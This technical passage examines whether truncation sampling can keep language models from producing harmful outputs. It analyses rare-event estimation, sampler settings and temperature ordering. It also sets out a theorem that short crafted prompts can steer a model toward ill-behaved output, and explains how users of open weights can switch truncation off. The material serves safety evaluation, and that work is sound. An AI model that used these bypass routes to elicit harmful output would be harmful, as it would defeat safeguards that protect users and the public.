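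A fixed cutoff, as in epsilon sampling, is the most sensible starting point for excluding tokens that should have zero probability. It removes too many good tokens in contexts where many are plausible, but this does less harm than keeping bad ones. When no token passes the cutoff, the software should end the output instead of falling back to the most likely token, which may also be one that should have zero probability.

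Developers also can't use a quality test to choose $\epsilon$. If every context in the MAUVE experiment were like the narrow one and the developers used top-k, 18 or 19 of the roughly 5.1 million tokens in the 5,000 texts would be noise. MAUVE compares whole collections of texts, so a stray token in fewer than 20 of them would barely change its score. Human judges who see 70 tokens from each text would probably miss the stray tokens too.

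Quality tests can also favour a cutoff that is too *low* to exclude every off-support token, if the added variety outweighs an occasional bad token. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that a cutoff that perfectly excludes off-support tokens may not be the best for a given task. A developer should set $\epsilon$ from the probabilities of known off-support tokens, as the previous section described, and then use quality tests to measure any loss in quality.

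### Which legitimate language a cutoff removes

*The Truncation Blind Spot* measures part of this drawback using the exclusion rate, the share of tokens in human-written text that truncation removes. It covers five models, from GPT-2 XL to the 11-billion-parameter Falcon 2, on English fiction, news and Wikipedia articles.

| Rule and setting | Human tokens removed | Average number of tokens kept |
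|---|---|---|
| Top-k 50 | 8.1% | 50 |
| Top-p 0.9 | 8.8% | 86 |
| Top-p 0.95 | 4.7% | 211 |
| Epsilon 0.0009 | 6.7% | 44 |
| Epsilon 0.0003 | 4.2% | 91 |
| Eta with $\epsilon$ = 0.0009 | 5.3% | 89 |

Epsilon at 0.0003 removes slightly fewer tokens from human-written text than top-p at 0.95, even though it keeps fewer than half as many tokens on average. So contexts as wide as the invented example are probably too rare in ordinary writing to make a fixed cutoff impractical. At the same value of $\epsilon$, eta removes fewer human tokens than epsilon because its cutoff is sometimes lower and never higher.

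A loss of 4.2% is still noticeable. If the losses were independent, only about 1.4% of human passages of 100 tokens would survive intact. (The study warns that they may not be independent, so the real figure could be quite different.)

The measurements also suggest that most of what the cutoff removes is legitimate. At $\epsilon=0.0003$, the removed tokens together have about 4% of the model's probability on average, and human writers choose them 4.2% of the time. If much of that 4% were noise, people would choose these tokens less often than the model's probabilities imply. The match holds only on average, and according to the study, it doesn't rule out errors by the model. It also comes from ordinary human text, so it provides little evidence about contexts that no demonstrator would have written. But in ordinary contexts, raising the cutoff probably removes far more good language than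 noise.

The losses fall mainly on content words, such as nouns and verbs. In a separate analysis of three GPT-2 models, top-k at 50 removed 24.4% of the tokens in these words but only 2.7% of those in function words, such as "the" and "of". Top-k at 10 removed more from Wikipedia (20.4%) than from news (15.7%), perhaps because encyclopedia articles use more specialised vocabulary. Top-p at 0.9 instead removed slightly more from news.

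These figures don't show whose language disappears, because the study doesn't divide writers by dialect or background. Dhamala, Kumar and colleagues (2022) provide related evidence in *An Analysis of the Effects of Decoding Algorithms on Fairness*. They gave GPT-2 and GPT-Neo prompts about people of different genders, races, religions and sexual orientations, then used a classifier to estimate how often the generated text expressed a low opinion of the group.

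Dhamala and colleagues found that stricter settings gave less negative text overall but larger differences between groups. At the strictest top-p setting they tested, 14.2% of GPT-Neo's outputs about Christians were negative, compared with 37.6% of those about atheists. At the most permissive setting, the figures were 34.9% and 45.5%. The gap shrank from 23 points to 11 because the share of negative outputs rose more for Christians. However, the study measured how models write about a group, not whether they can still write like its members.

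Truncation is likely to hurt minority voices. As an earlier section showed, a cutoff of 0.0003 can remove the characteristic words of a demonstrator who wrote 0.1% of the training text. Suppose there are 100 such demonstrators, and in some context each would use a different regional word with probability 0.2. Each word then has a probability of only 0.0002, so the cutoff removes all 100, even though together they have 2% of the probability and the demonstrators who use them wrote a tenth of the training text.

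The effect is strongest at the start of a text. Once a user has written a few sentences in a dialect, that context makes the dialect's words likely enough to survive truncation. If the prompt is in standard English, the model may never produce the first dialect word that would make the next one likely.

A developer can check for this by calculating, for each group of remaining demonstrators, the share of human tokens that truncation removes. The overall share can hide a large loss. If 1% of the text came from a group that lost 30% of its tokens, and everyone else lost 4%, the overall share would be only 4.3%.

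## Measuring whole outputs instead of single tokens

A truncation rule works on one token at a time, but a fraudulent email is hundreds of tokens long. Knowing which tokens the rule allows is not enough to tell how often the model will write such an email.

Let $B$ be the set of all outputs that show some behaviour, in every possible wording. Its probability under truncation is

$$P'(B)=\sum_{y\in B}\ \prod_{t=1}^{T}p'(y_t\mid y_{<t}),$$

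where $p'$ is a token's probability after truncation and $T$ is the number of tokens in the output $y$. The sum is zero only if *every* output in $B$ contains at least one dropped token.

### Why a cutoff on tokens doesn't limit a behaviour

An output stays reachable if the truncation rule allows each of its tokens, however small the product of their probabilities is. With epsilon sampling at 0.0003, every allowed token has a probability above 0.0003, and rescaling can only raise it. An allowed output of 50 tokens therefore has a probability of at least $0.0003^{50}$, or about $10^{-176}$. Nobody will ever see an output that unlikely, so it means little that one long output is in the support, and the useful measure is the total probability of all wordings of the same content.

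Suppose a scam message has 50 tokens, with two equally likely choices for each. Each of the $2^{50}$ wordings has a probability of about one in $10^{15}$, but together they have a probability of one. If a truncation rule dropped one choice at some position, half of the wordings would become impossible. Rescaling would then give their probability to the other half, and the model would write the scam just as often.

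In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 2 models 50 tokens of *The Great Gatsby*, a book in the training data, and calculated how likely the models were to continue with the next 50 under top-k sampling with $k=40$. For 1,289 passages, the 70-billion-parameter model had zero probability of producing the exact text because at least one token was outside the top 40. Yet near-copies with at most five token edits had a total probability of at least 0.001 for each of these passages, and 0.86 for the highest. Many of the edits were trivial. In one passage, a version that differed only in the spacing around a dash had a probability of 0.777.

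Memorised text is an extreme case because the model has learned one particular sequence and tends to return to it after a small change. Far more wordings count as a behaviour such as fraud than as a given passage of Fitzgerald. To exclude fraud, truncation has to block a step that all of its wordings share.

### How truncation changes long outputs

Truncation can have no effect on a particular behaviour of a model and still change nearly all of its long outputs. If a rule removes 1% of the probability at each step, then $1 - 0.99^{500}$, or about 99.3%, of 500-token outputs sampled without truncation contain at least one token that the rule would have removed.

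| Probability cut at each step | Runs that leave the allowed sets: 50 tokens | 500 tokens | 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39% | 99.3% | over 99.99% |
| 0.1% | 4.9% | 39% | 99.3% |
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% |

The rule moves all the probability of the outputs it removes to those that survive, so it does not make the model 99.3% safer. In the 500-token case, each surviving output becomes $1/0.99^{500}$, or about 152, times as likely.

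Truncation therefore makes a behaviour less frequent only if outputs that show it are less likely to survive than other outputs. Suppose one in 10,000 untruncated outputs is harmful. If harmful outputs survive at the same 0.66% rate as other outputs, their frequency stays at one in 10,000. If 5% of them survive because their language is more predictable, their frequency rises to about 7.6 in 10,000. This could happen with generalised behaviour, which a model may write almost entirely with its most likely tokens.

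### Nested allowed sets and the separation bound

Khanbayov and Kurban show how to calculate the most that two truncation rules can differ on any outcome. Nearly all rules in use sort the tokens by probability and keep everything down to some rank. For any two such rules in the same context, one therefore allows every token the other allows. They checked this on almost a billion logged cutoffs and found no exceptions among rules of this type.

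(Locally typical sampling is one of two rules they list that don't fit. It prefers tokens whose value of $-\ln p_i$ is close to the entropy, so it can drop the most likely token. At one common setting it did so on 8.8% of steps.)

Let $A$ be the narrower rule and $B$ the wider one in some context, with retained masses $Z_A$ and $Z_B$. Each token that both keep has probability $p_i/Z_A$ under one rule and $p_i/Z_B$ under the other. The total variation distance between the two distributions is then

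$$1-\frac{Z_A}{Z_B}.$$

In the coffee example, a rule that keeps three tokens has a retained mass of 0.95, and a rule that keeps four has 0.99. The distance is $1-0.95/0.99$, or about 0.04. This equals the probability of "flask" under the wider rule, since "flask" is the only token that the wider rule keeps and the narrower one removes.

To extend this to whole outputs, Khanbayov and Kurban run both rules together. At each step they draw a token from the wider rule. If the narrower rule also allows it, both outputs get that token. Otherwise the narrower rule draws again, and the two outputs continue separately from there. Each output still has the distribution it would have had alone, and the chance of staying together at step $t$ is the ratio $r_t$ of the smaller retained mass to the larger. The chance that they split within $T$ steps is

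$$\mathrm{Sep}_T=1-\mathbb{E}\left[\prod_{t=1}^{T}r_t\right],$$

where the average is over outputs drawn from the narrower of the two allowed sets at each step. Outputs that never split are identical, so they can't differ in any behaviour. The frequency of a behaviour under one rule therefore can't differ from its frequency under the other by more than $\mathrm{Sep}_T$.

If one of the "rules" is no truncation, its retained mass is always one, and the formula gives the 99.3% calculated above. $\mathrm{Sep}_T$ equals the total variation distance between whole outputs in this case, and for any other pair in which one rule never keeps more tokens than the other. In many pairs, however, the rule that keeps more tokens changes from one context to another. In the previous section's invented examples, top-p kept fewer tokens than top-k in the narrow context and more in the wide one. After such a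 change, $\mathrm{Sep}_T$ is still a valid bound but can be larger than the true distance.

### What a large bound shows

Khanbayov and Kurban compared min-p at 0.05 with top-p at 0.95, using a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 200 GSM8K problems. The bound was 72.2% for outputs of 256 tokens and 94.5% for outputs of 1,024 tokens. When they ran the pairs, 73% and 93.5% diverged, close to the prediction. A constant difference of only 0.5% between the retained masses would give the 256-token figure.

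The differences in accuracy were tiny by comparison. These are four of the eight pairs they tested at 256 tokens, from separate runs:

| Rules compared | Bound on the difference | Difference in accuracy (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-p 0.05 and top-p 0.95 | 0.710 | 1.7 | 0.0 to 3.4 |
| Top-k 10 and top-p 0.70 | 0.992 | −2.3 | −5.2 to 0.6 |
| Top-k 10 and top-k 320 | 0.541 | 0.3 | −0.9 to 1.5 |
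| Top-k 80 and top-k 320 | 0.174 | 0.0 | −0.4 to 0.4 |

In all eight pairs, the difference was at most 2.4% of the bound. Two outputs can easily use different phrasing and still reach the same answer.

A large bound shows that the rules usually produce different text, but not whether they differ in a particular behaviour. When one rule is always narrower, the outcome on which they differ most is whether the output stays within the narrower rule's allowed sets. Even with a bound of 0.99, the narrower rule could eliminate all harmful outputs, if they are exactly the ones that leave those sets, or it might not change how often they occur, if they stay within those sets as often as harmless outputs do.

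A small bound would be much more informative but is hard to get. To guarantee a difference below 0.1 over 1,024 tokens, the retained masses can differ by only about one part in 10,000 on average. The matched pairs that Khanbayov and Kurban measured differed by at least 130 times that much. By the same formula, guaranteeing a difference below one in a million over 500 tokens requires the masses to differ by less than two parts in a billion on average. Two noticeably different rules are unlikely to be that close, so a developer has to measure the behaviour directly.

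### Sampling, and what zero cases can prove

The obvious test is to run the model many times and count the harmful outputs. A single one disproves the exclusion, but finding none doesn't prove it. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no harmful output in $M$ independent runs is $(1-p)^M$. With 10,000 runs, this chance is 5% when $p$ is about 3 in 10,000, so a test that finds no harmful outputs still allows a rate of about 300 in a million uses.

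Ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about three million runs, and rare outputs are often even less likely than that. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes plain sampling as computationally infeasible for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion.

Measuring a rate takes many more samples than detecting that it is above zero. If the rate is 1%, about 300 samples give a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, but Cooper and colleagues estimate that reliably measuring a 0.1% rate takes about 100,000. Sampling also can't show what truncation contributed if the model produces no cases with or without truncation.

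A developer can calculate a known text's exact probability under truncation without sampling. They run the text through the model once, look up each token's probability and check whether the rule keeps the token. This takes little compute and is worth doing first with the text that the removed demonstrators wrote, since any passage whose tokens all survive disproves the exclusion. But the check covers only the exact wordings tested. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token passage has over a trillion variants that differ from it in at most two tokens.

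*Importance sampling* makes rare cases easier to find. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) creates an unsafe version of the model by changing its internal activations, samples from that version, and weights each output by how much less likely the original model is to write it. For example, an output with a probability of one in 100 in the unsafe version and one in a million in the original counts as one ten-thousandth of a case. With 500 samples, the method can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

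The same weighting should work for a truncated model, where an output with any dropped token would count as zero. But the estimate will be too low if the unsafe version rarely uses the wordings that the truncated model prefers.

### Extrapolating from the most susceptible queries

The methods above mostly concern a single query, but the risk in real use often comes from the few queries most likely to succeed. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used a small test set to predict how bad the worst query would be in a much larger set.

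For each query, they measured the *elicitation probability*, the chance that a sampled output shows the behaviour. They converted each probability $p$ to a score, $-\ln(-\ln p)$. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that the highest scores should rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fitted a line to the ten highest scores and extended it.

Suppose the worst query in 100 has a probability of about one in 100 million, and the worst in 1,000 about one in a million. The value of $-\ln p$ falls by a quarter, from 18.4 to 13.8. If each further tenfold increase in the number of queries lowers it by another quarter, the worst query in 100,000 has a probability of about 4 in 10,000, even though none of the first 1,000 would have looked dangerous in an ordinary test.

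In the main experiments, another model wrote 100,000 queries asking for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. Jones and colleagues tested two Claude models and their base versions on up to 1,000 queries, then predicted the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The predictions were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Misuse forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were that close 86% of the time.

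The method's predictions were off by a factor of about 50 on average across all settings. It underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed sentence, which takes a single pass to calculate but leaves out every rewording. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled outputs and counted any that contained a key word. The forecasts were still fairly accurate, and 75% of the time they correctly predicted whether the worst query's probability would exceed one half. The study covers at most a thousandfold increase in queries, always from the same source, and doesn't include attackers who adapt to the model.

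Truncation can also reduce a query's elicitation probability to exactly zero, which makes its score minus infinity. If this happens for nearly every query, there may be fewer than ten usable scores to fit.

A developer could get around this by using the probabilities before truncation to predict when a necessary token will pass the cutoff. Jones and colleagues made similar predictions about the probability of a key word, given the words before it in a harmful sentence. They predicted how often it would exceed thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9 in cases where it hadn't done so in the test set, and their average error was a factor of about six or seven. A developer could instead set the threshold to the truncation cutoff and apply it to the least likely token in each harmful text. Jones and colleagues didn't test whether the forecasts stay accurate at a threshold of 0.0003.

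### Searching the tree of possible outputs

The possible outputs form a tree that starts at the prompt, branches at each token and ends in complete outputs. Truncation prunes this tree, so in principle someone could visit every remaining branch and learn exactly which outputs the model can produce.

In *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees*, Li, Zenn and colleagues (2026) search the pruned tree in a fixed order. They first complete an output by always taking the most likely token, then return to the unexplored branch with the highest probability, complete it the same way, and repeat. Unlike random sampling, this never produces the same output twice. The total probability of the outputs found so far, which they call *coverage*, shows how much of the tree is left to search.

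A full search finds exactly the outputs that the truncated model can produce, but Li and colleagues say it can be infeasible. They wanted better answers to maths and coding problems, and in most experiments they used an epsilon cutoff of 0.05, which allows at most 19 tokens at each step. At high cutoffs, exploring the whole tree sometimes took fewer than 32 outputs.

A cutoff of 0.0003 kept 91 tokens on average in the human text discussed in the previous section. If it kept that many at every step, there would be about $4\times10^{19}$ possible ten-token outputs, which is too many to enumerate. Anyone using the method for a safety test would also have to turn off a shortcut that abandons a branch once ten consecutive tokens match an earlier branch. The shortcut rarely affects the answer to a maths problem, but it could hide a harmful ending.

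A partial search can still give guaranteed limits on the probability that a model's output fails a fixed test. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) always expands the most likely unfinished output and applies the test to each finished one. The total probability of the outputs that fail is the lower limit, and adding the probability of everything still unresolved gives the upper limit.

On prompts designed to elicit toxic text, the average limits for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model were 9% and 32%. These are useful for a common behaviour but far too wide to show that a rare one is absent. Each prompt took about two minutes, with at most 2,500 passes through the model for responses of up to 32 tokens. (The authors verified the model without truncation, at temperature 1, and their guarantees don't cover other settings.)

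Wadhwa and colleagues prove that their search order needs the fewest possible passes to expand every unfinished output above a given probability, so a better order won't solve the problem. If that probability is one in a million, there can be almost a million such outputs at each length, and a search over 32 tokens could take up to 32 million passes. The less likely branches would remain unresolved, and their total probability could be large.

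Looking only for harmful outputs takes less computation. Cooper and colleagues use a beam search that follows the 20 most likely partial outputs under top-k sampling, then adds up the probabilities of the matches it finds. In one example, this took about as much computation as 20 random samples and found 89% of the probability estimated from 10,000 samples. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) also calculates a lower limit from part of the tree. A lower limit can show that a model is unsafe but not that it is safe, because harmful outputs may be in branches that the search never visited.

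A full search is practical when the output is short and has a fixed format. If a model must choose one token from a menu, such as "approve" or "reject" for a payment, a single pass gives the entire allowed set for that prompt.

### A proposed test with matched models

None of these methods shows whether a harmful output comes from the removed demonstrators or would have occurred anyway. A more direct test would be to train two models on the same text, except that one also sees a *marked* demonstrator, whose behaviour is harmless but easy to recognise, and then sample both models with and without truncation. This experiment is only a proposal.

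| Marked demonstrator in training data | Sampling | What the marked behaviour's frequency measures |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No truncation | how well the model learned the behaviour |
| Yes | Truncation | whether truncation can replace removal |
| No | No truncation | how much remains after removal |
| No | Truncation | whether truncation eliminates what remains |

The last two rows matter most for someone who has already removed a demonstrator. Training should use the same model size, number of tokens and starting values, with neutral text replacing the marked text. Several pairs would be better than one, since training runs differ by chance.

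Three kinds of mark would cover the three kinds of removed behaviour. An invented web address that appears nowhere else would test smoothing noise. An answer that the model can work out from two facts known to different people could test generalised behaviour. A sequence of steps that only the marked demonstrator takes together, though others take them separately, would test combined behaviour. If the demonstrators are simple programs, the experimenters know the true support and can count every departure from it.

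The prompts should include ordinary contexts and some that only the marked demonstrator would have written, because a model may have little information about the second kind. To compare the rules fairly, the experimenters could choose settings that remove the same share of tokens from new text by the remaining demonstrators. They would need more than one setting per rule. Khanbayov and Kurban matched rules by average retained mass and still got bounds above 0.99.

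Running truncated and untruncated sampling together can also reduce the random error in the comparison. In experiments on GSM8K, this cut the variance by a factor of 1.2 to 3.8 compared with separate runs on the same prompts. This method works only within one model, because two separately trained models rank the tokens differently.

The marked behaviour needs to be common enough to measure. If it appears in one in 1,000 untruncated outputs from the model that never saw the marked demonstrator, 10,000 outputs should contain about ten cases. Finding none in 10,000 truncated outputs would be good evidence that the truncation rule reduces the behaviour. It would not rule out a rate of 3 in 10,000, so the experimenters should also check the marked texts token by token and search for near-copies.

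Small models would take less compute, but their results might be too optimistic. In the *Gatsby* experiment, the number of passages that the model could reproduce only as near-copies rose from 76 at 7 billion parameters to 1,606 at 70 billion.

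## Testing the exclusion under changed decoding settings and hostile prompts

In the tests described so far, the developer chooses the sampling settings and the prompts. Once a model is in use, other people may choose both. A zero probability that depends on a particular cutoff, temperature or context can then become positive, even though the model hasn't changed.

### Who controls the sampler

Truncation is part of the sampling code, not the model's weights. If a developer publishes the weights, anyone who downloads them can sample however they like. Developers often recommend settings, but nobody has to follow them. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeChain*, list the defaults for several reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer:

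| Model | Temperature | Top-p | Top-k |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 distilled models | 0.6 | 0.95 | – |
| Skywork-o1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | – |
| QwQ and Sky-T1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 20 |
| Gemini-Thinking (hosted by Google) | 0.7 | 0.95 | 64 |

All rows except the last come from public configurations for open-weight models. Anyone who runs one of these models on their own computer can remove the truncation entirely by setting top-p to 1 and switching off top-k, so truncation doesn't rule out any token for them.

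On a hosted service, the provider runs the sampler. Users can change only the settings the provider accepts, and providers have been accepting fewer. According to Anthropic's *Release Notes* for August 2025, users of Claude Opus 4.1 could set temperature or top-p but not both, and Anthropic kept that rule for Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenRouter, a company that routes requests to many providers' models, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 no longer supports temperature, top-p or top-k, and the programmer Simon Willison reports the same for Claude Sonnet 5.

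OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature and top-p from their requests unless "reasoning effort", a setting for how much the model reasons before it answers, is "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer "none", but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't, so users of those two models can't set temperature or top-p.

Fixed settings stop users from changing a provider's cutoff, but they also make the cutoff harder for outsiders to check. The same OpenAI rule removes access to token probabilities, which a tester would need to measure how close a harmful token is to the cutoff. OpenRouter ignores top-p for Claude Opus 4.7, so a tester who compared 0.5 with 0.99 there would run the same sampler twice and might wrongly conclude that truncation has no effect.

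If a provider applies its own cutoff first, it can let users choose temperature and top-p without giving up the exclusion. Those settings then act only on the tokens that remain, so users can shrink the allowed set but not enlarge it.

### Temperature before or after truncation

The order of temperature and cutoff matters because temperature changes the probabilities that the cutoff acts on. In the narrow distribution from the section on choosing a rule, four good tokens have probabilities of 0.96, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.005, and 50,000 noise tokens share the remaining 0.005. Suppose one noise token is harmful and has a probability of 0.0001, while the others share the rest equally. A cutoff of 0.0003 drops the harmful token.

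If the software first applies a temperature of 1.5, it raises every probability to the power 2/3 and divides by the sum of the results, which is about 2.19. The harmful token's probability becomes

$$\frac{0.0001^{2/3}}{2.19}\approx\frac{0.00215}{2.19}\approx0.001,$$

so it passes the cutoff. The other noise tokens still fail, and rescaling then raises the harmful token to about 0.0019. That is 19 times its probability with no truncation at temperature 1.

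In general, write $S$ for the sum of all the probabilities after raising them to the power $1/T$. A token passes a cutoff of $\tau$ after temperature $T$ if

$$\frac{p^{1/T}}{S}>\tau,\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad p>(\tau S)^T.$$

A cutoff of $\tau$ after temperature therefore has the same effect as a cutoff of $(\tau S)^T$ on the original probabilities. For the distribution above and $\tau=0.0003$, the values are:

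| Temperature applied first | Harmful token's probability at the cutoff | Result | Equivalent cutoff on original probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.000002 | dropped | 0.0033 |
| 1.0 | 0.0001 | dropped | 0.0003 |
| 1.2 | 0.00042 | kept | 0.000067 |
| 1.5 | 0.00098 | kept | 0.000017 |
| 2.0 | 0.00059 | kept | 0.000026 |

The harmful token already passes the cutoff at a temperature of 1.2. The equivalent cutoff is slightly higher at 2.0 than at 1.5 because at 2.0 the long noise tail holds 92% of the probability, leaving less for the harmful token. The sum $S$ also differs between contexts, so no single adjustment to $\tau$ corrects for a given temperature in every context.

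If truncation comes before temperature, changing the temperature can't restore a removed token, because zero raised to any positive power is still zero. (If the code sets the removed token's score to $-10^{15}$ instead of minus infinity, restoring it would take a temperature of around $10^{13}$.) The model can therefore produce the same set of outputs at every positive temperature. Temperature still changes how often each output appears, so a harmful output whose tokens all pass the cutoff can become more common.

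Top-k and top-nσ keep the same tokens whether temperature is applied before or after truncation. With epsilon, eta, top-p and min-p, the order can change which tokens are kept, and if temperature comes first, each temperature is in effect a different truncation rule. A developer who uses one of these four methods and applies temperature first has to repeat the exclusion test across the full range of temperatures that users can choose.

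### Safety measurements under different settings

Jiang and colleagues measured how decoding settings affect the safety of reasoning models. Their harmful requests came from StrongReject, where they are plainly worded, and WildJailbreak, where they are written to get around a model's safeguards. Llama-Guard, a classifier model, labeled the responses safe or unsafe. In a pilot study, it had agreed with human labels on 88.2% of 272 responses.

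In one study, higher temperatures made two distilled R1 models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, less safe. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the share of requests that received five safe responses out of five fell from 30% to below 20% as the temperature rose to 1.2. Changing top-p or top-k had no significant effect.

In *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making Before Chain-of-Thought Generation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the same two R1 models after giving them extra safety training. Temperature again had the largest effect, and harmful responses to WildJailbreak rose sharply when it was set above 0.8. Higher top-p and top-k values also tended to make the models less safe, but the effect was milder.

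The disagreement may come partly from measurement. The repeated-sampling tests that Jiang and colleagues ran on their full list of models used only 60 and 50 requests. At those sizes, a 30% rate has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, which could hide a mild effect. Chen and colleagues used a different judge for these tests, GPT-4o-mini, which tends to call too many responses harmful. When they compared four judge models with the majority view, only 77% of the responses that GPT-4o-mini called harmful were harmful by that standard.

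The extra safety training could also explain the difference. If a model usually complies with a harmful request, its harmful responses consist largely of likely tokens, which every truncation rule keeps. After safety training, the model is likely to refuse, and more of the harmful responses start with a less likely token that a strict rule could drop. Neither study tested this explanation.

Jiang and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model responded safely to only 36.4% of StrongReject requests under greedy decoding, the strictest possible truncation. Under its default settings, it responded safely to 35.3% of a smaller set of these requests. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely next token, so the unsafe responses it produced were not sampling noise. Nobody had removed any demonstrators from the models in this study, but generalised behaviour could resist truncation in the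 same way.

Both studies measured rates of several percent or more, so they provide little evidence about rare behaviours. Neither reports results for a fixed cutoff such as epsilon. High temperatures also make some models incoherent, as described earlier, so a change in the safety score at those temperatures can have more than one cause.

### Why a zero doesn't carry over to other contexts

The sampler recalculates the set of allowed tokens at every step. After "She poured the coffee into the", a cutoff of 0.01 excludes "senate". After "In November the voters sent her to the", "senate" is one of the most likely tokens and the same cutoff keeps it, so a token's exclusion in one context doesn't show that it will be excluded in another.

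Since truncation doesn't apply to the prompt, a prompt can contain text that the truncated model could never have produced, and so put the model in a context that it could never have reached by itself. A developer who samples a million outputs from ordinary prompts has tested only the contexts those prompts lead to. Someone who *wants* the excluded behaviour will look for other contexts. (A prompt can also supply knowledge that the developers filtered out of the training data, which the next section covers.)

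In the earlier example, where one demonstrator wrote 0.1% of the training text, a prompt with a few tokens typical of that person made a harmful token likely enough to pass the cutoff. Wolf and colleagues prove that such a prompt always exists under certain conditions.

### The theorem of Wolf and colleagues

The theorem starts from a score that rates each sentence for some behaviour, from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). It then splits the model's distribution over whole texts into two parts:

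$$P=\alpha P_-+(1-\alpha)P_+.$$

$P_-$ is the ill-behaved part, $P_+$ is the rest, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the ill-behaved part before any prompt. The theorem has three assumptions:

- The weight $\alpha$ is above zero.
- The average score of the next sentence from $P_-$ is at most some negative number $\gamma$, whatever the prompt.
- The two parts stay distinguishable. If $P_-$ writes a text of any length, the KL divergence between its next sentence and that of $P_+$ is more than $\beta$ on average.

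Under these assumptions, for any $\varepsilon>0$ there is a prompt after which the whole model's average score is below $\gamma+\varepsilon$. The prompt needs about

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac1\alpha+\ln\frac1\varepsilon+\ln4\right)$$

sentences. The model then behaves almost as badly as $P_-$ alone, however small $\alpha$ was.

The proof first uses the odds that a text $s$ came from the ill-behaved part, which Bayes' rule gives as

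$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}.$$

By the third assumption, text from $P_-$ raises the logarithm of these odds by more than $\beta$ per sentence on average. At least one text must do as well as the average, so some text of $n$ sentences multiplies the odds by at least $e^{\beta n}$. Wolf and colleagues then show that the average scores of $P$ and $P_-$ after the prompt $s$ can differ by at most

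$$2\cdot\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{P_+(s)}{P_-(s)}.$$

This limit shrinks by a factor of $e^{\beta}$ with each sentence, and at the stated length it is below $\varepsilon$.

The required prompt length grows only logarithmically as $\alpha$ shrinks, so making the behaviour much rarer helps very little. In experiments with Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimated that $\ln(1/\alpha)$ was between 18 and 30 and $\beta$ between 5 and 20. These values put $\alpha$ between about one in 66 million and one in 10 trillion, but with $\varepsilon=0.1$ a prompt of two to seven sentences is enough. Reducing $\alpha$ a thousandfold adds at most 1.4 sentences.

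Common safeguards also lengthen the required prompt without removing the problem. If a provider samples $n$ responses and shows only the best-behaved one, the required prompt grows by $(\ln n)/\beta$ sentences, which is again 1.4 sentences for 1,000 responses and $\beta=5$. A fixed opening prompt that asks for good behaviour adds a number of sentences roughly proportional to its own length. In a conversation, the model's well-behaved replies count as evidence for $P_+$, so the user has to write more to outweigh them.

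### Whether exact zeros escape the theorem

The theorem doesn't apply if $\alpha$ is exactly zero. Removing demonstrators sets their weight to zero only in the data, because softmax still gives every text a positive probability. One can therefore always define $P_-$ as the model's own distribution over texts that show the behaviour and $\alpha$ as their total probability, which is positive for any behaviour that some text can show.

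Whether that $P_-$ satisfies the third assumption depends on the kind of behaviour. A single noise token may have no lasting effect on the surrounding sentences. If $P_-$ otherwise produces the same sentences as $P_+$, further sentences add no evidence and the theorem gives no guarantee. Generalised behaviour is more likely to meet the assumption, because a model that has learned how fraudsters write can recognise that style across many sentences.

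(Noise can still become likely through repetition. GPT-2 often continues a phrase that a prompt repeats, as Hewitt and colleagues found, so a prompt that repeats an invented web address could make the address likely. The user would already have the address in that case.)

Truncation does produce exact zeros, but only after the network has used the prompt. The network updates the weight of $P_-$ with its own untruncated probabilities, and the cutoff then acts on the result. Write $w(c)$ for the weight of $P_-$ in context $c$, and take a harmful token $x$ that $P_+$ never produces. A cutoff of $\tau$ excludes it only if

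$$w(c)\,P_-(x\mid c)\le\tau$$

in every context that a user can create.

Suppose $\ln(1/\alpha)=18$, each sentence of the prompt adds 5 nats of evidence for $P_-$, and $P_-$ gives the harmful token a probability of 0.2. The token's overall probability is then about 0.00007 after two sentences and 0.0095 after three, so a cutoff of 0.0003 excludes it after two sentences but not after three. After four, the weight of $P_-$ is 88%. Truncation therefore helps against weak or accidental prompts but fails against deliberate ones, even before the behaviour becomes common.

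A limit on prompt length could prevent this, and Wolf and colleagues mention it as a possible safeguard in theory. But if prompts had at most ten sentences and no sentence could add more than 5 nats, $\alpha$ would still have to be below about 3 in $10^{25}$ for the same cutoff to hold. Claude Sonnet 5 accepts a million tokens, enough for tens of thousands of sentences. A length limit is more realistic where users can only fill in a short form or choose from a menu.

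Wolf and colleagues remark that greedy decoding and nucleus sampling don't stop these prompts, because the whole model converges to $P_-$. This is plausible when the bad behaviour consists of likely tokens, but it doesn't follow for every truncation rule. Suppose $P_-$ does harm by choosing one of 10,000 tokens, each with probability 0.0001. Top-p sampling at 0.95 keeps 9,500 of them, but epsilon sampling with a threshold of 0.0003 keeps none, even when $w(c)=1$. If the software then ends the output instead of falling back to the most likely token, the harm is impossible in that context. Real harmful behaviour seldom depends on such an even choice, though, and if a prompt narrowed the choice to a few tokens, those tokens would pass the threshold.

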